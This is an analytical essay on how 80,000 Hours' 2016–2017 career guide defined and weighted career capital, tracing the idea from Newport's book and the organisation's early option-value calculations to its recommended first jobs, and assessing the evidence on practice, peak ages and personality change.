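# Career capital in 80,000 Hours' 2016–2017 career guide

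## Before the guide: the origins of career capital and the case for keeping options open, 2011–2015

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. A group of students and graduates in Oxford started it in 2011, and the name refers to the length of a working life: 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. In 2016 and 2017 it published a career guide written mainly by its co-founder Benjamin Todd. Todd advised young readers to begin by building "career capital", meaning anything (skills, connections, credentials, savings) that would put them in a better position to make a difference later. He also advised them to keep it flexible, so they could use it in many kinds of job.

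Both recommendations are older than the guide. The term "career capital" came from a book about job satisfaction, and the preference for flexibility came from 80,000 Hours' attempts, in or before 2014, to estimate how quickly the best opportunities for doing good were changing.

### The founding of 80,000 Hours

The organisation grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good for others and then act on the answer. Todd came to the movement as a student, through a lunchtime talk by the philosopher Toby Ord on how much a year of healthy life costs under different treatments. The best treatments were up to a thousand times cheaper than the standard that Britain's health service applies. Todd thought that if charities differed that much, careers probably did too.

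In February 2011 Todd and William MacAskill, then a doctoral student in philosophy, gave a lecture on which careers do the most good. MacAskill argued for earning to give, taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Todd then argued that research, government work and advocacy might do even more good. Between 20 and 30 people attended. Five or six changed their plans, and several of those pressed the speakers to start an organisation. These numbers come from Todd's later accounts, in 80,000 Hours' *Why read this guide?* and in an oral history that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022, which differ slightly.

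### Newport's career capital

In the book edition of the guide, 80,000 Hours (2017), Todd recommends Cal Newport's *So Good They Can't Ignore You* as the place "where we learned the term". Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, published it in 2012 as an attack on the advice to follow your passion. Summarising the book in a podcast interview, Chicago Booth's *So Good They Can’t Ignore You*, he argued that people who love their work tend to have autonomy, a sense of mastery and good relations with others. Jobs with those traits are scarce, so a worker needs something scarce to offer in return. Career capital is Newport's name for the "sum total" of a person's rare and valuable skills. The worker builds it through hard, deliberate practice, then uses it to bargain for more control over the job. Newport thought the choice of field mattered much less, and was content for someone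 with two interesting options to flip a coin.

Which skills count as capital depends on the market. In a winner-take-all market, a single skill decides who succeeds. A television writer, for example, needs to write better scripts than other people. In an auction market, an unusual mix of skills can be valuable. Newport's example was an environmental engineer who had run a startup and knew the carbon markets, and who ended up at a clean-technology venture capital firm.

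Management scholars used the term "career capital" before Newport did. *Building Career Capital*, a study of business leaders who changed roles within one British construction company, traces the idea to a framework that DeFillippi and Arthur set out in 1994. According to the study, Arthur, Inkson and Pringle had turned that framework into a theory of career capital by 1999, with three parts: knowing why, knowing how and knowing whom.

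80,000 Hours changed the purpose of career capital. Newport treated it as a way to get a satisfying job, while Todd treated it as a way to help other people more effectively. They also drew different lessons about changing fields. When an interviewer asked Newport about a student with ten years in information technology who wanted to move into general management or private equity, Newport advised against a drastic jump: "You're losing all of your capital and you're starting from scratch." He approved of a move that reused existing skills, such as taking an IT job inside an investment firm. If capital mostly belongs to a field, it makes sense to stay near that field. But someone who expects to change fields anyway can accept the same premise and decide to build capital that will still be useful after the move, which is roughly the position 80,000 Hours eventually took.

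When Todd finished his degree in 2012, he had to choose between 80,000 Hours, an investment job that would let him earn to give, and a PhD on the economics of climate change. He recalled in 80,000 Hours' oral history that "we didn't really have the idea of career capital at that point", so he compared the three by their likely impact over the next five or ten years. In *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, a later edition of the guide's chapter on career capital, he writes that if he had used the concept, he would probably have wrongly judged finance to be better career capital than starting a nonprofit. He says running 80,000 Hours taught him more and introduced him to better people.

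Todd cannot know how the finance career would have gone, so this is weak evidence about finance. He worried that people associate career capital with the most obvious credentials, and he thought that knowing the concept in 2012 might have made him keener on finance or the PhD. He still found the term useful, because treating career capital as a quantity let a person weigh it against immediate impact, which vague advice to "get skills" did not.

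### Two articles on keeping options open

80,000 Hours set out the case for flexibility in two web articles. *Why and how to keep your options open* cites sources accessed on 16 October 2014. *How important is keeping your options open?* is undated but very probably earlier, because its author promises a future post on how to keep options open, which is a topic the other article covers.

The undated article began by asking why so many elite graduates go into finance and consulting. At Princeton, more than 30% entered finance alone. Unpublished research by Aspen Impact Careers had suggested that the main reason was a wish to keep options open. The article considered this reasonable even for people with purely personal aims, since new graduates know little about what they will enjoy or do well. Altruists also need to learn which cause, or problem area, is most worth working on, and that changes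 over time. Someone retiring when the article was written had started work when the big issue was nuclear war and nobody was discussing AIDS or climate change. People's values change too, and someone who comes to care more about animals may want to leave global health altogether.

Two considerations favoured having an impact straight away. Having an impact is motivating, and a person who postpones it may lose heart. Also, some knowledge about which causes work comes only from people trying them. The author gave this second consideration little weight, expecting most new information to come from research.

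### The GiveWell poll

To estimate how fast the best opportunities were improving, the author polled several people who had done prioritisation research (comparing causes and charities by how much good they do) at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the parent organisation of 80,000 Hours. The poll asked how much more effective the top charity recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, would be in two years. The answers ranged from 50% to 300%, and several respondents expected gains of that order to continue for significantly longer.

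The author then applied these figures to careers. If the best option becomes 1.5 times as good and you cannot move to it, you forgo a third of the impact you could have had. If it becomes four times as good, you forgo three quarters. 80,000 Hours put the loss at 30–70% a year, and claimed that over ten years someone who could switch causes would have six times the impact of someone who could not.

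The author did not show the calculation behind the six, but it is easy to reconstruct by dividing the ten years into five two-year blocks. The person who cannot switch produces 1 unit in each block, or 5 in all. If the best option doubles every two years, the person who keeps switching produces 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units, which is 6.2 times as much. Growth of 50% every two years, the lowest answer in the poll, gives 1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.4 + 5.1, or about 13.2 units, and a ratio of 2.6. The highest answer gives a ratio of 68. This range is too wide to be a useful estimate, although even the lowest ratio favours the person who can switch.

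The respondents were forecasting the success of their own line of research. In a note to the October 2014 article, 80,000 Hours conceded that "We can expect this group to be biased" but held that the lowest answer was still a strong reason to keep options open. That reply works for donations but less well for jobs, because a donor can easily redirect next month's gift, while an employee has to find a new job and become good at it. The undated article acknowledges this difficulty but leaves it unresolved. Hardly anyone had studied the impact of careers, so progress might be quick, but careers are probably harder to evaluate than charities. The article falls back on the argument that people who learned so much about spending money well would surely learn something about spending working lives well. I find this plausible, but it doesn't show how much they would learn.

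### Eight, fifteen and 255 units of impact

An appendix to the October 2014 article gives a second calculation. Suppose a person produces one "unit of impact" every five years, or eight units over a 40-year career. In the next version, an option twice as good turns up after five years, which 80,000 Hours thought likely, and the person takes it and stays. The remaining seven periods yield two units each, for a total of 15. In the last version, an option twice as good as the current one turns up every five years, and the person takes every one.

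| Years of career | Never switches | Switches once | Switches every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6–10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 11–15 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 16–20 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 21–25 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 26–30 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| 31–35 | 1 | 2 | 64 |
| 36–40 | 1 | 2 | 128 |
| **Total** | **8** | **15** | **255** |

The rate of improvement is modest compared with the poll's, since growth of 50% every two years would multiply effectiveness by about 2.8 in five years. The total is so large because the improvement continues throughout the career. The best job available at the end has to be 128 times as good as the best one at the start, and the last 20 years supply 240 of the 255 units. The poll provides no evidence that growth compounds for that long.

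The comparison between 8 and 15 needs only one doubling, so it deserves more attention. Flexibility is worth seven units only if the person with eight units can never move to the better job, and few people are in that position. If that person spends years 6 to 10 retraining, achieves nothing in the meantime, and then takes the better job, the total is 1 + 0 + (6 × 2) = 13, and the advantage of flexibility falls to two units. The advantage disappears if the better job requires five years of specialist preparation from everyone, because the flexible person then also has to stop and train, and also ends with 13. In that case, only someone who happened to specialise in the right subject at the start reaches 15.

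The appendix also assumes that the flexible person does as much good in the first five years as the committed one. If the flexible person achieved nothing in those years, they would still reach 14 units, against 8 for the person who stayed put, but would be only slightly ahead of the retrained person's 13. The table doesn't allow for anyone getting better at their work, either. Someone who doubled their output through practice after five years would also reach 15 without switching, which is close to Newport's reason for telling people not to abandon their field.

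The arithmetic in the illustration is sound, but it describes one situation, in which better options keep arriving and a generalist can move straight into them. It leaves out the costs of switching jobs, which 80,000 Hours knew about. The same October 2014 article recommended saving money partly because donations, "unlike switching jobs", carry very few transitional costs.

### Flexibility through commitment

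80,000 Hours was more careful in its practical advice than in its numbers. In both articles it warned against treating open options as a reason to dabble or delay. According to the undated article, the best way to have options later was often to succeed at something now, gaining skills and meeting people. 80,000 Hours called what this builds "career capital". In October 2014 it told readers to commit to paths where they could excel and also gain widely useful resources, such as transferable skills, recognised credentials, a broad network, savings or a public platform like a newspaper column.

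If success in almost any path opens doors, people may indeed give up little by staying flexible, but some of the specific tactics plainly required sacrifices. 80,000 Hours suggested starting in a high-status corporate job such as consulting, because moving from there into the social sector is easier than moving the other way. People who follow this advice spend those years mostly not working on the problems they care about. The undated article's author acknowledged that such trade-offs remained and left them for a later post.

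During these years, 80,000 Hours had not yet settled how to use career capital or when to recommend it. Todd recalled in the organisation's oral history that the team did not consider its advice ready until around 2015. That summer, 80,000 Hours entered Y Combinator, an American startup programme, to take the advice to many more people.

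## What the guide meant by career capital and how much weight it gave it, 2016–2017

In the 2016–2017 guide, Todd turned career capital into a checklist for comparing jobs. 80,000 Hours divided it into skills, connections, credentials and runway (how long a person could live comfortably on savings with no income). This is broader than Newport's definition, which covered only rare and valuable skills.

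### The four components

Todd suggested judging a job's value for building skills by what you will learn in it. He included transferable skills such as communication, data analysis and management, along with knowledge and personality traits. He thought people learn fastest under a good mentor, and that anyone who wants to do good also has to learn about the world's most pressing problems.

Connections depend on who you will work with and meet. People find openings, spread ideas and start projects through people they know, so Todd wanted readers to meet influential people who also cared about social impact.

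A job builds credentials if it will be a good signal to future employers or collaborators. Credentials include degrees, such as a law degree, but also achievements and reputation. A writer can point to a good blog, and a programmer to code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

Runway depends on how much money you will save and how much you spend. Someone with $18,000 who needs $3,000 a month has six months of runway, or twelve if they could live on $1,500. 80,000 Hours recommended at least six months for financial security, and ideally 12–18 months, which is enough to attempt a major career change. It also told readers to pay off high-interest debt before donating more than 1% of their income or taking a big pay cut for the sake of impact.

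Todd gave no formula for combining the four, but he warned that a brand-name employer is easy to overrate because it is easy to notice, and that skills, achievements, connections and reputation matter at least as much.

### Where character came in

The 2016–2017 guide did not list character as a separate component of career capital. Todd mentioned it under connections, saying that the people you spend time with shape your character. In an appendix he cited research from *Connected*, a book on social networks by Christakis and Fowler. In one study, a person was 15% more likely to be happy if a friend became happier, and 6% more likely if a friend of a friend's friend did. This finding was about happiness, and Todd offered the wider claim about character only as a guess.

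In the 2023 edition of the guide, 80,000 Hours made character a fifth component of career capital. It told readers to ask whether a job would help them develop virtues such as generosity, humility, integrity and good judgement. 80,000 Hours' *What you should know about our updated career guide* links the change to a growing concern that people might cause harm with their careers while trying to do good. Under the earlier four components, a job that made someone more skilled, better connected, more employable and richer would have scored well even if it also made them less honest.

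### Personal fit as a multiplier

Career capital was one of four factors the guide used to compare jobs. The others were role impact (the opportunities a job gives someone to do good now), supportive conditions (engaging work, good colleagues, adequate pay and hours, and fit with the rest of life) and personal fit (a person's chances of excelling at the job if they work at it).

80,000 Hours built the framework up in steps. Good done in the short term is roughly role impact times personal fit, because someone who is twice as good at a job takes twice the advantage of what it offers. Good done in the long term is career capital times personal fit, for the same reason. Supportive conditions cover whatever else makes a job satisfying. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, describes the resulting structure, which as a formula is:

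(role impact + career capital + supportive conditions) × personal fit

The reasoning is stronger for the first two terms than for the third. Being good at a job may well make it more engaging, but it doesn't change things like the length of the commute.

80,000 Hours gave rules of thumb for weighing the factors instead of fixed weights. Early in a career, career capital should count for more than role impact, because there are usually plenty of good ways to invest in oneself. It should count for less later on, or if the problem a person wants to work on is urgent. People who are unsure about their long-term plans should favour flexible capital. The more altruistic someone is, the less weight they need to give supportive conditions.

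Todd called personal fit "probably more important than the other three factors" and said 80,000 Hours would never recommend a high-impact job that a person would be bad at. He reasoned that a few people account for much of what a field achieves. Some researchers, for instance, publish at least fifty times as fast as others. He also expected good performers to gain reputation and contacts almost anywhere, so he thought people should consider fields that fit them well even if those fields looked poor for career capital.

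Career capital had a limited role in the guide, as a way to choose the next job or two. After that, the reader was supposed to have somewhere to use it. To narrow down a list of careers, Todd has readers score each one on impact, personal fit and job satisfaction, and he adds career capital only for short-term options.

### Scoring two jobs

80,000 Hours suggested scoring each option from one to five on every factor, and said readers could add up the scores for a rough ranking. That is simpler than the formula, and it can give a different answer. Suppose a graduate has offers from a consultancy and a small research charity, and scores them like this:

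| Factor | Consultancy | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| Role impact | 2 | 3 |
| Career capital | 5 | 3 |
| Supportive conditions | 4 | 2 |
| Personal fit | 3 | 5 |
| **All four added** | **14** | **13** |
| **Other three added, then multiplied by fit** | **33** | **40** |

The consultancy scores higher if the graduate adds all the factors together, but the charity scores higher if they multiply fit by the total of the others. With addition, a point of fit counts as much as a point of any other factor. With multiplication, one more point of fit raises the consultancy's score by 11, while one more point of career capital raises it by 3. The two methods can rank the jobs differently only if one job has the better fit and the other has the higher total on the remaining factors.

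Since the graduate is at the start of a career, they might double the weight on career capital. The products become 48 for the consultancy and 55 for the charity, so the charity still leads by 7. No extra weight on career capital would put the consultancy ahead, because each additional unit of weight adds 5 × 3 to the consultancy's product and 3 × 5 to the charity's. The result could differ with other scores, but the example shows how a strong preference for career capital can make no difference to the ranking when fit is a multiplier.

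A small mistake about fit can change the result. If the graduate's fit with the charity is 4 instead of 5, the charity's product drops to 32 and the consultancy scores higher. Todd argued in the same chapter that people are bad at predicting what they will be good at. In the meta-analysis he relied on, even work samples, the best selection test that employers use, had a correlation of only 0.54 with performance. Multiplying also assumes that someone who scores 4 is twice as good as someone who scores 2, which a five-point scale can't guarantee. 80,000 Hours told readers not to follow the total blindly and, if it looked wrong, to work out why.

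80,000 Hours' *What should you look for in a job?*, the web version of the framework, adds advice about risk. Readers can give a risky job a range of scores instead of a single one. Altruists can reasonably accept a small chance of a very large impact, but 80,000 Hours advised them to be cautious with career capital because a ruined reputation also closes off later jobs.

### Should you wait to make a difference?

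The rule that career capital comes first depends on whether it is better to give time and money now or later. An 80,000 Hours appendix called "Should you wait to make a difference?" summarises research on this question by Oxford University's Global Priorities Project.

The main argument for acting now was that other people take the best opportunities first. This matters most in small, fast-growing areas, where early work achieves the most. Against this, 80,000 Hours had already argued for keeping options open because research improves and people's views about causes change. It could not decide which argument was stronger for global poverty, because aid as a whole was growing slowly, but the portion going to the most cost-effective programmes might have been growing quickly.

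For time, as opposed to money, Todd gave the most weight to the return on investing in oneself. Invested money grows at much the same rate throughout life, whereas many people become far more capable in their first twenty years of work. Someone who improves early also has longer to use the improvement. Todd therefore advised readers to look for a job that offered both impact and career capital, and to lean towards career capital if they had to choose, unless a problem or opportunity was especially urgent. In the meantime, they should keep donating, volunteering or going to conferences so that they didn't lose the habit of doing good.

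The more working years a person has left, the less training has to raise their productivity to be worthwhile. Suppose a person spends two years training and achieves nothing else in that time. If they have 40 working years ahead, they make up for the lost work by becoming about 5% more productive in the remaining 38. With 20 years ahead, they need a gain of 11%. The required gain is larger if work is urgent. If the good that a year's work can do shrinks by 5% annually, the person with 40 years ahead needs a gain of nearly 13%. A graduate with decent training should easily achieve gains of this size, which supports Todd's rule, although the calculation doesn't measure how much a particular job teaches.

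### The ages at which people peak

To show how much people can improve, Todd argued that most of them reach the height of their impact in middle age. He noted that income usually peaks in the 40s and inferred that most people need about 20 years to reach their peak productivity. He also gave a table:

| Typical age at peak | Fields |
|---|---|
| About 30 | Pure mathematics, theoretical physics, lyric poetry |
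| About 40 | Chemistry, psychology |
| About 50 | Medicine, philosophy, history, novels |
| 55 | Business, judged by the average age of S&P 500 chief executives |
| 55 | Politics, judged by the average age of US presidents in their first term |

The last two rows give the ages of people in office rather than measuring output. Boards and voters rarely pick 30-year-olds, however able, and the US constitution bars anyone under 35 from the presidency. Income has a similar problem, because many employers pay more for length of service.

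The rows on science and the arts have better support. One of Todd's sources was a review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, *Age and outstanding achievement* (1988), which discusses both the age curves and how they can mislead. According to the extracts in Pmarchive's *Age and the Entrepreneur*, output typically rises fairly fast to a peak and then declines gradually. Poets, pure mathematicians and theoretical physicists peak in their early 30s or before, while novelists, historians and philosophers peak in their late 40s or 50s. The proportion of a person's works that are major neither rises nor falls with age, so people produce more major works in their best years because they produce more works overall.

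Experience could still be useful, since practice may be what lets people work faster. Simonton reports in *Does Creativity Decline with Age?* that years since starting a career predict output better than age does, and that late starters peak later. This is good evidence for Todd because it suggests that something about doing the work matters, not just growing older. *A Minimal Theory of Creative Ability* attributes the early rise in output to growing expertise, which then levels off.

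But a physicist gains most of those years of experience by doing physics. Simonton's evidence supports staying in a field long enough to get good at it. It gives much less support to putting off the work one cares about to train somewhere else, because years spent elsewhere may not count toward that experience.

### How much practice explains

Todd's second piece of evidence was that expert performance in established fields takes 10 to 30 years of focused practice. He took this from research led by the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, who had argued since 1993 that differences in performance come largely from "deliberate practice", or structured activity designed to improve performance. Ten years is a common figure in this literature; Simonton, in *Creative development as acquired expertise*, describes a "10-year rule" and cites a study of 76 classical composers, who typically composed for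 ten years before their first masterwork.

In the same footnote, Todd cited *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014), which disputes Ericsson's larger claim. The researchers combined 88 studies covering 11,135 people. They squared the correlation between accumulated practice and performance to get the share of the differences in performance that practice statistically explains. They later corrected their figures and reported the new ones in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020).

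| Field | Share explained, 2014 | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | Less than 1% | 1% |
| **All fields** | **12%** | **14%** |

Most readers of a career guide were going into professions, where practice explained almost none of the differences in performance. Todd left these figures out of the guide, but in an appendix he acknowledged a debate about how much practice matters compared with talent and luck, and warned that Ericsson was the strongest advocate for practice. He also noted that practice matters more in predictable activities. Macnamara and colleagues had found that it explained 24% of the differences in performance in highly predictable activities, such as running, and 4% in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aviation emergency.

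The result for professions is fragile because it comes from only seven correlations, covering 321 computer programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. Macnamara and colleagues suggested that deliberate practice may be harder to define in such work, and that some people may have needed less practice because they started with more expertise. Poor memory of past practice could also distort the results, though probably in Ericsson's favour. Practice explained 20% of the differences in performance when researchers interviewed people about their past, but only 5% when people or computers logged the hours as they happened.

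Ericsson's side objected in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* that Macnamara and colleagues had replaced the original definition of deliberate practice with a more general one. Hambrick and colleagues replied that Ericsson had rejected 87 of their 88 studies, including several that he had earlier cited as support. In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated Ericsson's 1993 study of violinists with some changes of method and did not reproduce its core finding.

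A stricter definition of practice would not help the guide much. If practice counts only when a teacher designs it, as Ericsson sometimes held, very little of a junior consultant's or civil servant's work would qualify, and they could learn even less about their own prospects from research on violinists.

None of this contradicts Todd's more modest claim that almost anyone can improve at most skills. As Hambrick and colleagues explain, practice can greatly improve each person's performance and still account for little of the difference between people, if they start at different levels or learn at different speeds. In one experiment, a student trained for more than 200 hours and went from remembering 7 random digits to 79. In another study, chess players reported needing from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice to become masters. At 1,000 hours a year, that is 3 to nearly 24 years. Readers can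 reasonably expect to improve with practice, but they can't infer from the 10-to-30-year figure how good they will become or how long it will take.

### Training or seniority

The guide contains another reason to doubt that years of experience make people good at their jobs. The meta-analysis of hiring methods that 80,000 Hours used to show how hard performance is to predict also gives a correlation of 0.18 between job experience and performance. This means experience accounts for about 3% of the variation in performance between people. Years of education had a correlation of 0.1, and age had almost none (−0.01). Like the practice figures, these correlations compare different people, so they don't show how much each person has improved. But they make it unlikely that chief executives are 55 mainly because the job takes 30 years to learn.

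Seniority is a simpler explanation for the business and politics rows. Older people have had more time to win promotions, which bring staff, money and authority, so they can achieve more even if their skills stay the same. Rising through an organisation still builds career capital as Todd defines it, because his definition includes connections and reputation as well as skills. But if position accounts for much of the increase, a young reader should care less about where they will get the best training and more about where they can rise, and whether their influence there would help with the problems they care about.

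The peak ages can't distinguish between these explanations or show that people who train first end up doing more good than people who start on a problem straight away. To show that, 80,000 Hours would have needed to follow similar graduates who made different choices. Instead, it had evidence from its own advising, where Todd reported seeing many people become more successful, happier and more capable after investing in themselves.

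## Why the guide put flexible capital first, and the jobs it recommended, 2016–2017

Todd warned people early in their careers against neglecting career capital altogether and against building capital that is useful in only one kind of job. 80,000 Hours illustrated the second mistake with three people who had to change course.

Kate (a pseudonym) joined a nonprofit straight after university, soon found she couldn't advance any further, and went back to the corporate sector for several years. Topher began a philosophy PhD, realised he probably wouldn't get an academic post he wanted, and left to retrain. Tara worked as a pharmacist with the Red Cross, then decided she could do more good elsewhere, but her specialised knowledge was no use there. Todd recommended learning skills like marketing or management, which almost every organisation needs. His example of inflexible capital was expertise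 in Kenyan microfinance.

### Reasons to expect a change of direction

Todd expected readers' plans to change because jobs, problems and people all change. Some of the most sought-after jobs of 2016, such as data scientist, had not existed ten years earlier, and he thought automation might soon remove others. He repeated the argument from 80,000 Hours' early articles that the most pressing problems shift over time. He added that global health would probably improve so much in twenty years that it would become less pressing, while new problems would come to light. He thought the option to switch was worth having even if it slightly reduced a person's impact in the short run.

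Todd also argued that technology and global markets were raising the rewards for top performers. His examples included WhatsApp, which had 55 employees and more than 700 million users, and J. K. Rowling. This is a good reason to build career capital but not to keep it flexible, because people who want to be among the best in a worldwide market usually have to specialise, as Rowling did.

### How much people change

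Todd wrote that people's interests change more than they expect, citing Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson's *The End of History Illusion* (2013). The three psychologists surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, recruiting nearly all of them through the website of a French television programme about happiness.

In the first study, 7,519 people filled in a short personality questionnaire. Some, chosen at random, then filled it in again as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared the change each age group predicted with the change people ten years older remembered, for example 18-year-olds' predictions with 28-year-olds' memories. People predicted less change than the older group remembered. Later studies found the same gap for values, such as security and success, and for tastes, such as a favourite food or hobby.

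The older group might have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check, the researchers used a survey of 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. They measured stability with a correlation that equals 1 if nobody changes. It was 0.52 for the Americans' actual scores, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change, so people seemed to remember past change about accurately but predict too little future change. In a final study of 170 people, participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see a band that week that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

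Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers had not followed anyone to see whether their predictions came true, and that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. If someone thinks they are equally likely to become one point more outgoing or one point less, their best guess is their present score, which the study would count as a prediction of no change. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated the second objection. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and found the gap again.

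The result for tastes has a similar weakness. A person who gives each of five favourites a 40% chance of changing should answer "the same" to every question, even though two of the five will change on average. When the researchers used participants' original answers, on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", the standardised effect fell from 0.19 to 0.06.

*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) now provides better evidence on personality. It combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. Over a lifetime, average personality traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. Yet a representative sample of 887 Americans rated personality as changing less than nearly everything else they were asked about. They were judging people in general, so this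 doesn't show that they misjudged their own futures.

None of these studies measured interest in kinds of work, and long-term research on vocational interests gives Todd less support. These interests become much more stable between about 18 and 22, remain so for the next two decades, and are more stable than personality. A first-year student therefore has more reason than a new graduate to expect their interests to change. Todd also gave a better reason for new graduates to be cautious, which is that they have hardly tried any jobs.

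### How uncertain a reader has to be

Todd's rule that uncertain people should favour flexible capital applies most at the start of a career. He didn't say how uncertain someone must be, but that depends partly on how much specialist capital is worth in other fields. Suppose specialist capital is worth 10 in its own field and 2 anywhere else, while flexible capital is worth 7 everywhere. Specialising is then better only if the person is more than 62.5% likely to stay in the field. If the specialist capital is worth 5 elsewhere, the threshold falls to 40%. Someone who is fairly unsure can therefore still do well to specialise if much of what they gain will carry over.

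Todd wanted readers to commit to a path, as 80,000 Hours had advised in its early articles, and to choose one that built capital useful in many other paths. He distinguished this rule from the advice "don't close any doors", which leads some people to avoid committing to anything.

### Employers that train people quickly

Todd's first suggestion was to join a growing organisation with a reputation for high performance. Growth gives junior staff responsibility sooner, and a good mentor or team helps them learn. His main options were these:

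| First job | Todd's reasons |
|---|---|
| Technology company | Ambitious colleagues, technical skills, a growing sector |
| Management consultancy | Heavy investment in training, experience of several industries, exits into almost every sector |
| Accounting or other professional services | Similar benefits and easier entry, but less prestige and fewer exits |
| Small, fast-growing company with a good boss | Many kinds of work and rapid promotion |
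| Government leadership scheme, such as Britain's Fast Stream | A good start for policy or the social sector |
| Think tank, or work for a politician | Prestige and a first step into policy |
| Major media company | Communication skills and connections |
| Teaching scheme, such as Teach First | Demanding work and rapid training |
| Top nonprofit, such as GiveWell | Colleagues who care about social impact |

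He thought the first four suited people who were especially uncertain. The others made more sense for people already leaning towards a particular area, although he considered them good first steps in general.

Todd recommended consulting, though 80,000 Hours later did so much less. He argued that the firms make people work hard, train them and surround them with productive colleagues, and that other employers know the jobs are hard to get. He believed that consultants who move into public or social work often reach senior positions sooner than they would have otherwise. His example was Rob Mather, who started in sales and consulting and went on to found the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveWell's top-rated charity when Todd was writing. Mather said those early jobs taught him the management and persuasion skills he used to keep the charity lean.

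Law and investment banking offer similar training and prestige, but Todd preferred consulting for five reasons. The industry was growing while the other two were flat. It seemed to lead to a wider range of jobs, the early work was often more engaging (though "often still boring!"), and consultants saw several industries. There were also stronger arguments that parts of law and banking do harm. Law also required expensive training. But consulting paid less, so someone fairly set on earning to give might reasonably choose a harmless area of law or banking if it suited them.

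All of this advice was for people who didn't know what they wanted. Todd said that readers with a clearer long-term aim could probably find something better than consulting. He also took seriously the danger of getting used to the lifestyle, and suggested that readers promise their friends they would leave after a set number of years.

### Degrees, skills and achievements

Todd recommended graduate study to people unsure about academia only if the degree would still be useful outside it. He thought an economics PhD might be the most attractive. Economists could move into other social sciences, policy or well-paid corporate work, and more than 90% of them could get research positions, compared with about half of biology PhDs. He also recommended computer science and applied mathematics, since mathematicians can move into physics, biology or economics more easily than people in those fields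 can move into mathematics. A philosophy PhD offered few alternatives to academia. One student, Dillon, couldn't imagine studying anything but philosophy until he learned about research on how interests change. He tried minor courses in economics and computer science, liked them more than he expected, and planned a PhD in economics.

A quicker option was to learn a skill that employers wanted. Todd said he knew many people with no background in technology who had found well-paid programming jobs within six months. He recommended "bootcamps", intensive three-month courses that he said often placed over 90% of their students in jobs, without giving a source. Similar courses in data science mainly took people with science PhDs. Marketing was useful to almost any organisation, so someone could learn to sell toilet paper and later do the same work for a charity, or earn to give if that failed.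 Peter, a political science graduate, considered law and charity work but taught himself to program and became a data scientist at a startup.

Todd's remaining suggestion was to "do what contributes", because impressive achievements make the best career capital. Starting an organisation can teach its founder a lot even if it fails. Niel Bowerman campaigned on climate change at university, became a better advocate and founded a think tank, then moved on to other risks such as pandemics.

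Bowerman's career complicates the case for flexible capital, because the benefits of climate advocacy carried over to another problem even though the field looks specialised. This fits Todd's advice to consider any field that suits you, even one that looks poor for career capital.

### What five nonprofit leaders said

Todd supported the advice to begin in business by writing that leaders of effective nonprofits had told 80,000 Hours that people usually advance faster in the corporate sector because the training is better. They had also said "that's where they hire from". *What do leaders of effective nonprofits say about working in nonprofits?* (80,000 Hours, September 2015) contains their full answers. 80,000 Hours asked five people, all working for international development charities that GiveWell recommended, whom they hired, which skills were scarce, what they would advise graduates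 who eventually wanted to work in the field, and when it made sense to join a nonprofit straight from university.

Three of them leaned towards starting outside the nonprofit sector. Paul Niehaus of GiveDirectly advised joining whichever organisation had the best reputation for performance and mentorship, and said that almost all his hires came directly from the private sector. Will Snell of Development Media International had gone straight into nonprofit work and wished he had spent four or five years in business first. Rob Mather favoured business for someone equally drawn to business and nonprofit work, but called this a personal view. He told graduates who really wanted a nonprofit job to "go for it".

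The other two gave different advice. Katrin Verclas of Evidence Action recommended a graduate degree and specific technical skills. Alan Fenwick, founder of the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, told humanities graduates to look for jobs in charities. He thought a year in an effective charity was worth as much to an employer as a new master's degree.

Todd's summary was firmer than these answers. Only Niehaus described recruiting mainly from business, Mather had not been hiring, and nobody compared how fast people advance in the two sectors. 80,000 Hours had warned in 2015 that the sample was small and covered only international development. The interviews give good reason to think that some well-run charities value business experience, but they don't show that a reader who wants to work at a nonprofit should usually avoid starting at one.

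### What the stories can show

Todd's other support came mostly from individual careers, which can show that a route exists and how it might work. David, for instance, considered a PhD in international relations, then worked in finance and started and sold a business. He later asked startup founders to pledge some of their shares to charity, and raised $70 million in legally binding pledges in under a year. It is easy to see how his sales skills and network helped.

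But Todd chose these examples knowing how the careers had turned out. Readers can't tell how many consultants never left, or how many people taught themselves to program and found no work. They also can't tell what the people in the examples would have done otherwise. Todd wrote that Kate would have ended up ahead if she had gone straight into business, but she didn't, so nobody observed the result. Mather might have run an equally efficient charity without having worked in consulting. He was also one of the five interviewees, so his experience should not count twice. David's story would be just as good an argument for finance, which Todd ranked below consulting.

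The case for starting in business rests on plausible reasoning about training and on a few people's opinions, without a comparison of similar graduates who made different choices.

### The automation forecast

Todd warned that legal clerks, medical technicians and real estate brokers might soon be gone, and said researchers had estimated that about half of all jobs were at high risk within twenty years. The estimate came from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013). Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine measures of the dexterity, creativity and social skill a job requires, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of US employment.

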